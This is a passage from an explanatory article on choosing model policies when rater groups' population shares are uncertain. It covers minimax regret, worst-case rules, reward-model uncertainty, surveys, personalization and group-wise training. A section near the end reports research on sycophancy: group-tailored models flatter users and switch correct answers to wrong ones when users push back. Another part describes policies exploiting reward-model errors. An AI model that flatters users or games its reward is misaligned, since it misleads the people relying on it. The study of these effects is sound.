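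A model that mixes two policies can have a smaller maximum regret than either. If it answers like Bold with probability p and like Compromise otherwise, its regret is 1.2p at a share of 0.4 and 1.6(1 − p) at 0.8. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 4/7, where both are about 0.69. This mixture has a value of 5.91 at the mean share, only 0.09 less than Bold. But its lowest value is 4.51, well below the 5.2 of Compromise, so minimax regret is a poor choice for a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum.

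The rule also gives group C less power. Even if every weight vector is plausible, C's members can lose at most 1 point, compared with 3 for A's members under Compromise and 5.5 under Cautious. The largest regrets are still 4.5, 3 and 5.5, so the designer chooses Compromise. If C's members valued Cautious at 10, they would decide the outcome again. A small group can still overrule the others when its size doesn't affect the calculation, but only if its members could lose many points.

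Regret also doesn't depend on where each group's rewards have their zero, an advantage it shares with the averaging rule. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes every policy's V_w by the same amount, so the gaps between the best policy and the others stay the same. The groups' rewards still need a common unit.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example where regret also removes the effect of noise. A model must predict a number, but it can only choose 0.3 or 0.6, and the penalty is the squared error. In one population the true number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

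| Prediction | Loss, constant population | Loss, noisy population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule gives a prediction of 0.6, which lowers the loss in the noisy population by 0.03 but raises it in the other by 0.21. Most of the noisy population's loss is unavoidable, since even a prediction of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Regret leaves out loss that no available prediction can avoid.

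Similar reasoning supports minimax regret in medicine. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski and Tetenov recommended it for choosing treatments partly because standard hypothesis tests control how often errors occur but ignore how much patients lose from them. A company would also be ignoring the size of the loss if it kept Cautious until a survey showed with 95% confidence that Compromise was better. For shares from 0.4 to 0.8, waiting loses 0.7 to 1.9 points and switching loses none.

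### The influence of options nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an option can change the choice even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose a colleague adds Niche, the policy that gives A 2.5 and B 10. When A's share is 0.4, Niche is worth 7, which raises the regret of the other policies at that share.

| Policy | Largest regret without Niche | Largest regret with Niche |
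|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.2 | 3 |
| Compromise | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Cautious | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Niche | not available | 4 |

Adding Niche makes the designer switch from Bold to Compromise, even though Niche has more regret than any other policy. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that this can't happen under the worst-case rule over plausible weights, because adding or removing options doesn't change how that rule ranks the rest. Under minimax regret, a colleague who wants Compromise could get it by proposing Niche.

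Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where minimax regret arguably makes the wrong choice. Three models have these losses in two possible populations:

| Model | Loss in population 1 | Loss in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| f₃ | slightly more than 0.5 | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule chooses f₃. Minimax regret chooses f₂ because f₂ is very slightly closer than f₃ to f₁ in population 1, even though f₃ is far better in population 2. Without f₁, which neither rule chooses, minimax regret would also choose f₃.

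Defenders can reply that Niche isn't irrelevant. If A's share might be 0.4, Niche's value of 7 at that share shows how much the company could lose by choosing Bold. Removing an option that isn't the best at any plausible share would leave the other options' regrets unchanged. Cautious, for instance, is never the best between 0.4 and 0.8. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a condition of this kind among its axioms for a version of minimax regret.

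The condition also rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers come to prefer a product after the shop adds an inferior version of it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret can never produce this effect. Minimax regret also never selects a policy that another beats at every plausible share, since the better policy always has less regret.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats sensitivity to added options as the sign that someone perceives ambiguity. When the weights are known, this sensitivity disappears because the policy with the least regret is the one with the highest V_w.

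These replies are convincing only if the list of options is well founded. If the options are a few finished policies, the choice can depend on which ones somebody happened to train. During training, the comparison is with every policy the model could learn. That set is harder to manipulate, but it depends on the model's size and any KL limit. A designer should decide which policies count before calculating the regrets, and leave out any that the company couldn't release.

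### Training for low regret

Finding a policy's lowest value is easy when each group's share has a lower and an upper limit, but finding its largest regret can be much harder, because the designer has to find the best policy at each extreme point of the set of possible shares. With 20 groups whose shares can each be anything from 0 to 0.1, there are 184,756 extreme points. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that a related problem is NP-hard for general convex limits on the weights, so no efficient method is known for every case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for some common types of loss. It also finds that, under certain smoothness conditions, minimizing regret over a small ambiguity set is nearly the same as ordinary averaging.

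If every weight vector is plausible, the problem is simpler because the only extreme points are the vectors that give one group all the weight. A policy's largest regret is then the most that any group loses by not getting the policy that suits it best. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this measure for raters whose types are unknown.

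They first estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each type, whereas max-min training assigned each rater to a single group. They then train a separate policy for each type on comparisons weighted by these probabilities, and combine the results into one policy. The types start with equal weights, which training updates as in group robust preference optimization, but using each type's regret instead of its loss. A type gets more weight the further the combined policy falls short of that type's best policy. The rewards come from the type-specific policies. Their zero points are unknown, but these cancel because regret is a difference between rewards.

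They tested the method on simulated raters based on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and on invented personalities. These are the largest regrets for any type:

| Training | Survey answers | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Direct preference optimization on pooled data | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the type-specific policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

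The method had the lowest maximum regret in both tests, but neither test included training on the lowest reward for comparison, so the results don't show which kind of caution works better. The regrets also depend on the rater types the method found, so sorting raters incorrectly could affect both training and evaluation.

Finding the types can require different data. Suppose half of the raters want the opposite of what the other half want, and each rater makes one comparison. Every pair of responses then splits the raters 50-50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, asking each rater to choose among three responses solves this problem. For instance, suppose three responses have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for half of the raters and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. About 12% of raters would pick the response scored 0, compared with a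 third if everyone were indifferent.

### Regret when rewards are uncertain

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to errors in the reward model. For each prompt, an adversary can change the responses' scores by a total of at most δ. The developer chooses the policy that minimizes

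max over plausible rewards: [reward of the best policy − reward of π]

where both terms use the same changed scores. These changes stand for doubt about how good the responses are, not about the population shares. Moving A's share from 0.6 to 0.4, for instance, lowers Bold by 2 points and Compromise by 0.6, which uses a budget of 2.6. The same budget would also let the adversary raise Cautious from 4.5 to 7.1, which no population share could do.

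Minimax regret leads to less caution than the worst-case rule. Suppose three responses have scores of 5, 4 and 0, and δ is 2. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary lowers the score of whichever response the policy gives most often, so the best policy gives each of the top two responses half of the time. Under minimax regret, the adversary instead raises the score of a promising response that the policy gives too rarely. The best policy then gives the top response 75% of the time and the next one 25%, which makes more use of the ranking. Wang and colleagues proved that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy has a true reward at least as high as the worst-case policy's, even if the scores are wrong.

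For a fully flexible policy, their problem splits into one problem per prompt, since the adversary has a separate budget for each. It wouldn't split this way if the population shares were uncertain.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters on an imperfect reward model, and evaluated it with a stronger one that played no part in the training updates. Scores at first rose and then tended to fall as the policy exploited errors in the training reward. These are the highest improvements over the starting model, averaged over five runs:

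| Training method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, best version | 1.43 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 1.27 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Average of five reward models, minus their variance | 1.00 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The two standard methods, group relative and proximal policy optimization, used the reward model's scores without adjustment and still did much better than the worst-case method. Minimax regret did better still, but only when it increased δ as the policy moved away from the starting model and spread the adjustment over several sampled responses. A simpler version that adjusted one response at a time did slightly worse than the standard methods. A different reward model did the grading, so the results don't measure whether people would prefer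 the answers.

### When pessimistic reward models help

Combining several reward models doesn't always help. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, subtracting the variance improved the ensemble slightly, but it still did worse than the single reward model. The ensemble consisted of small models of various types, which may have been less accurate.

How much pessimism helps also depends on the quality of the reward model. The main experiment's reward model agreed with the evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. With a model that agreed on 95.2%, all methods gave similar results, since there were few errors to guard against. With a model that agreed on 73.6%, the policies exploited errors more and the differences between methods grew.

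Theory gives some support to pessimism when data are limited. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) splits the comparisons into equal parts, trains a cautious policy on each, and combines the policies pessimistically. The guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy well, not every policy the model could learn.

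Developers can also give an uncertain score less influence instead of assuming the worst. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a wrong score can distort training, using four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one mistakenly scores 20 and raises the average to 9. Ordinary training would then make the good answer less likely, because it is below average, and the bad one more likely. The paper's method estimates a range for each score and gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. The paper reports less exploitation of reward errors on three datasets, without the extra computation of running several reward models.

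Differences between the scores of an ensemble's reward models reveal little about uncertainty in the population weights if every model learns from the same rater pool. If 70% of the comparisons come from A, all the models can score Bold highest, even if the pool is very unrepresentative. A developer could train each model with different group weights, so that the differences in scores reflected uncertainty about the shares. But taking the lowest score for each response would again lose value by applying caution prompt by prompt. The developer should instead calculate each policy's total value under each set of weights, then apply the decision rule to the totals.

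### When caution is worth the cost

Caution is easier to justify when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the company will learn A's true share after one month and can then change the policy for the next 23 months. If A's share is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, starting with Bold gives an average value of 6.58 per month, and starting with Compromise gives 6.57. But if Bold drives B's members away for good, and we count a lost user's reward as 0, starting with Bold gives 6, while starting with Compromise still gives 6.57. So a designer who follows the averaging rule would start with Compromise even without any aversion to ambiguity.

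Severe harm can also justify caution under the averaging rule if the reward scale can represent it. In the worked example, a useless answer has a reward of 0, the bottom of the scale. If Bold could injure B's members, its reward for them would have to be negative. A reward of −5 would lower Bold's expected value to 4, and Compromise is better whenever that reward is below −0.5.

For a tiny group, the harm has to be much greater. If C makes up 1% of users and A makes up 60% of the rest, the averaging rule prefers Cautious to Compromise only if Compromise's reward for C is below about −128. That is almost 13 times the length of the original scale, but it may be reasonable for an answer that could lead to someone's death. A designer who can't put a number on such harm could rule out every policy that seriously harms any group, then apply the averaging rule to the remaining policies. This would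 protect C from injury without letting it overrule everyone else to gain one point.

The remaining case for caution is that designers may badly underestimate their uncertainty. If they treat the 700 raters from A and 300 from B as a random sample, they will put A's share between about 0.67 and 0.73. Bold is then the best of the three finished policies under averaging, the worst case and minimax regret. But if A's members were about nine times as likely as B's to join the pool, A's true share is 0.2, and Bold is worth 2 while Compromise is worth 4.6.

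A designer can check how large this kind of doubt must be to change the choice. Suppose there is some chance that the belief about A's share is completely wrong and no users are in A. If the mean share is otherwise 0.6, a 5% chance is enough to make Compromise better than Bold on average. The chance would have to exceed 72% to make Cautious better than Compromise.

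## Surveying the population or answering groups separately

A designer who is unsure of A's share can try to measure it before training, or can give different groups different policies so that less depends on the share. Either step may make it unnecessary to choose between decision rules.

### What a perfect survey is worth

Suppose a survey would reveal A's share, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The designer would then release Compromise at 0.4, where it is worth 5.2, and Bold at 0.8, where it is worth 8. Under the averaging rule, this plan is worth 6.6. Without the survey, the designer would choose Bold, which is worth 6, so the survey is worth 0.6 points. It changes the choice only when the share is 0.4, which happens half of the time, and Compromise is then worth 1.2 points more than Bold.

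| Rule | Best value without the survey | Value with the survey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6.00 | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| Smooth, a = 0.11 | 5.78 | 6.49 | 0.71 |
| Smooth, a = 0.2 | 5.76 | 6.41 | 0.64 |
| Smooth, a = 2 | 5.50 | 5.54 | 0.04 |
| Worst case over plausible weights | 5.20 | 5.20 | 0 |

The values for the smooth rule are certainty equivalents computed with the exponential φ, and the gains are computed from unrounded figures. As ambiguity aversion increases, the gain from the survey first rises and then falls. When a is below about 0.11, the designer would choose Bold without the survey, so the survey prevents a bad result at a share of 0.4. When a is higher, the designer would choose Compromise without the survey, so the survey helps only at a share of 0.8. The average user is already better off in that case, so a more averse designer gives it less weight.

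The survey has no value under the worst-case rule. Without it, the designer releases Compromise and is guaranteed at least 5.2. The survey doesn't raise that guarantee, because the share may turn out to be 0.4, where no policy is better than Compromise.

Adding Niche, which gives A 2.5 and B 10, seems to change this. The designer could then release Niche at low shares and Bold at high ones, which guarantees 5.71. But one model that answers like Bold three sevenths of the time and like Niche the rest of the time gives both groups 5.71 without any survey. This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the designer can train any mixture of the policies, and W contains every average of its members, then

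max over π of [min over w of V_w(π)] = min over w of [max over π of V_w(π)]

The left side is the best guarantee without a survey, and the right side is the guarantee with a perfect survey, which lets the designer pick the best policy for each w. Under these conditions, even a perfect survey of the shares does not raise the guarantee.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result for a policymaker with data on a new program. If the existing program does worst in a situation where the new one would be no better, keeping the existing program is optimal under the worst-case rule, regardless of the data. According to Manski, Savage recognized this problem in 1951 and called the criterion "ultrapessimistic".

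### Justifying a sampling budget

A team that needs money for better sampling therefore can't use its worst-case guarantee to justify the request. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguishes the value of information before someone learns it from its value afterward. Learning that the share is 0.8 raises the guarantee from 5.2 to 8, but learning that it is 0.4 leaves the guarantee at 5.2. Before the survey, the team can only say that the gain will be between 0 and 2.8 points.

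Minimax regret gives the team a better argument for surveying, because a perfect survey reduces the largest regret from 1.2 to zero. The team can also adopt a belief about the shares only to set the budget, and still use the worst-case rule to choose the policy.

A less precise belief may be enough. Suppose past launches suggest that A's share is equally likely to be between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.6 and 0.8, but don't show where it falls within either range. Without a survey, the highest guaranteed expected value is 5.5, from Compromise. If a survey shows which range is right, Compromise guarantees 5.2 in the lower range and Bold guarantees 6 in the upper one, for an average of 5.6. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* proves that more informative data are worth more when the plausible priors agree on how likely each survey result is, as they do here.

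When they don't agree, the designer may prefer to avoid partial information, as in the urn example. *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* found in an experiment that people may value information negatively if it stops them from hedging.

The survey can be small if the sample is random. Suppose ten randomly chosen users all answer. A designer who follows the averaging rule should release Bold if at least six of them belong to A. This leads to the wrong policy 17% of the time if the share is 0.4, and 3% of the time if it is 0.8. The sample is worth 0.47 points, nearly four fifths of the value of a perfect survey. Telling a share of 0.55 from one of 0.6 would take many more people, but a mistake there would lose at most 0.2 points.

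### Surveys a company could run

A company with existing users can draw a random sample from its accounts and ask a few questions about taste. The main difficulty is that many people won't answer. If half of them do, and 60% of those belong to A, then A's share of all users could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on how many of the people who didn't answer belong to A. With a 90% response rate, the range narrows to 0.54 to 0.64, which still includes 4/7, the share at which the best policy changes. Paying for reminders and incentives can therefore be more useful than contacting more people. Post-stratification may remove only part of this uncertainty.

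A company entering a new market can draw on data from the markets it already serves. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* analyzes a similar problem, in which a government uses results from other countries and assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between countries. Suppose A's share is 0.7 in one existing market and 0.5 in another. If the company assumes that the new market differs from the first by at most 0.1 and from the second by at most 0.2, the new share must be between 0.6 and 0.7, and Bold is best for any share in that range. The company can't test these limits by collecting more data from the old markets.

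Existing opinion surveys are a cheaper source. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, suggests reusing OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. These surveys cover the general public instead of a product's users, and their categories leave some people out. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, built 13 groups from the American respondents in OpinionQA. They excluded people who leaned toward neither party from the political groups and put divorced, separated and widowed people in one category.

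### A different policy for each group

If the designer can tell the groups apart, the model can use Bold for A's members and Cautious for B's. This is worth 10 × 0.4 + 4.5 × 0.6 = 6.7 when A's share is 0.4, and 8.9 when it is 0.8. The best single policy at each share is worth 5.2 and 8, respectively. At the mean share of 0.6, the gain over Bold is 1.8 points, three times the gain from the perfect survey.

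The averaging rule, the smooth rule, the worst-case rule over plausible weights and minimax regret all select separate answers, because separate answers are better at every plausible share. A survey of the shares can't change the choice, so it has no value under any of these rules.

This depends on identifying users correctly. If the model mistakes a fifth of each group for the other, A's members average 8.9 and B's members 3.6. When A's share is 0.8, the overall value falls to 7.84, below Bold's 8, and B's members would be better off with Compromise, which gives them 4. The error rate must be below about 17% for separate answers to do better at both shares than any one policy used for everyone.

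Asking users directly may be enough to identify their group. If people choose between a Bold answer and a Cautious one according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards as the scores, a single comparison correctly identifies about 99% of the members of each group. Real preferences are rarely this strong, however, and a user's taste may vary by topic.

### Learning for overlapping groups

If nobody belongs to more than one group, the company can train a separate policy for each group. But a user might be a woman, a parent and over 45, and those three groups may want different answers. Training a policy for every combination becomes impractical, since ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations.

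Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm named Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback. For a given prompt, it keeps a weight and a mix of responses for each group, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the next user and combine the mixes of all the groups that the user belongs to, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
2. Draw one response from the combined mix and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user which is better.
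3. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix toward the winner and away from the loser.
4. Raise a group's weight if its own mix favored the winner more than the combined mix did, and lower it if the reverse is true.

The finished policy averages the combined mixes from all rounds, so the answer a new user gets depends only on their group memberships. The algorithm doesn't need to know the groups' sizes, because it bases the size of each group's updates on the comparisons its members have already made.

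Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for all groups at once with high probability. Take any fixed mix that stays within the KL limit, and let its members compare its responses with the policy's. The fixed mix's share of wins minus its share of losses can't exceed a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((m − 1) / n_g)

where m is the number of possible responses and n_g is the expected number of comparisons from group g. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion then approaches at most the optimal factor that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population.

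If the groups don't overlap and cover everyone, this removes the need to know their shares. Let D be an upper limit on every group's distortion, and R_g* the highest reward that a fixed mix can give group g. For any weights,

V_w(π) = Σ w_g R_g(π) ≥ (1/D) Σ w_g R_g* ≥ (1/D) × V_w(best fixed mix)

However, the guarantee is weak for small groups. With four responses, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, lowering the bound to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 comparisons from a group. For a group that makes up 1% of users, that means about 20 million comparisons in total. Actual results can be much better than this bound.

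### Tests on coffee and explanations

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The six overlapping groups were all respondents, people aged 45 and over, women, parents, people who worked from home, and people with low to moderate self-rated coffee expertise. In a second test, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The comparison methods include Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix. These are the average distortions for the worst-off group:

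| Method | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the untrained mix served the worst-off group better than either method that trained one mix for everyone. Training moved those mixes toward the coffees most people liked, which lowered the average reward of several subgroups. Groupwise learning helped the worst-off group much more than the average respondent, whose reward was only about 1% higher than under Nash learning.

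The simulated raters in these tests always picked the response they had rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no finite guarantee. With less consistent raters on the coffee data (β = 4), the figures were 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average, and did not compare their method with others that use group membership. The tests therefore show that knowing a user's groups helps, but not that this algorithm makes the best use of that information.

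### Uneven gains and sycophancy

Training a model on one group's opinions might also teach it sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They made 156 versions by adapting each model to each of their 13 groups in three ways: a one-line description of the user in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the group's preferred answers, and direct preference optimization. They then measured how often each version favored its group's most popular answer on about 265 new questions.

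Direct preference optimization worked best, raising the average match from 40% to 47%. But groups with the same amount of training data gained unequally:

| Target group | Match before training | Match after direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy in seven ways, and within most groups some measures rose while others fell. Models trained for Democrats became more affirming toward people who described a personal conflict in which online readers had blamed them, while models trained for Republicans became less affirming. But when a user questioned a correct answer, the models trained for Democrats switched to a wrong one on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the models trained for Republicans. Averaging the seven measures would hide much of this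 variation, because opposite changes cancel out.

When users hinted at a wrong answer or doubted the right one, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 5.1 after direct preference optimization. The one-line description of the user's group raised the match with the group's opinions by only about one point, but it changed the sycophancy measures about as much as direct preference optimization did. Simply telling a model which group a user belongs to may therefore cause the side effects of tailoring with little of the benefit.

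Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may be due to chance. Some of the changes may also come from the model learning its group's values rather than learning to please. The trained models had no information about who was asking, so the results don't show how much a model would flatter a user whose group was specified.

### Personal preferences and shared rules

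Gârbacea would go further and adapt models to individuals, since most users are likely to be in the minority on something. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three independent questions, such as whether answers should be direct or include caveats, only 22% side with it on all three. Gârbacea argues that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. Personalization may also be affordable, since existing software can serve thousands of small personal adjustments to a model from one graphics processor.

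This argument is correct in the worked example if the model identifies users reliably, since separate answers give both groups more than Compromise does. It is less convincing for new users, because the model needs a default policy until it has learned their tastes, and the best default depends on the population shares.

Gârbacea also warns that a personalized model can infer users' politics or health from their tastes, manipulate them, or shield them from opposing views. But Gârbacea argues that giving everyone the same model narrows opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The proposed safeguards include letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them, but the paper doesn't test whether these safeguards would prevent manipulation.

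Gârbacea would personalize style, tone and level of detail, take more care with value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. The designer still needs weights wherever people disagree about a shared rule, such as how freely a model should discuss dangerous chemicals. If only a tenth of prompts require a shared answer, choosing wrongly between Bold and Compromise on them lowers the average across all prompts by at most 0.16 points, compared with 1.6 if every prompt required one. But those prompts may include the ones where a bad answer does the most harm.
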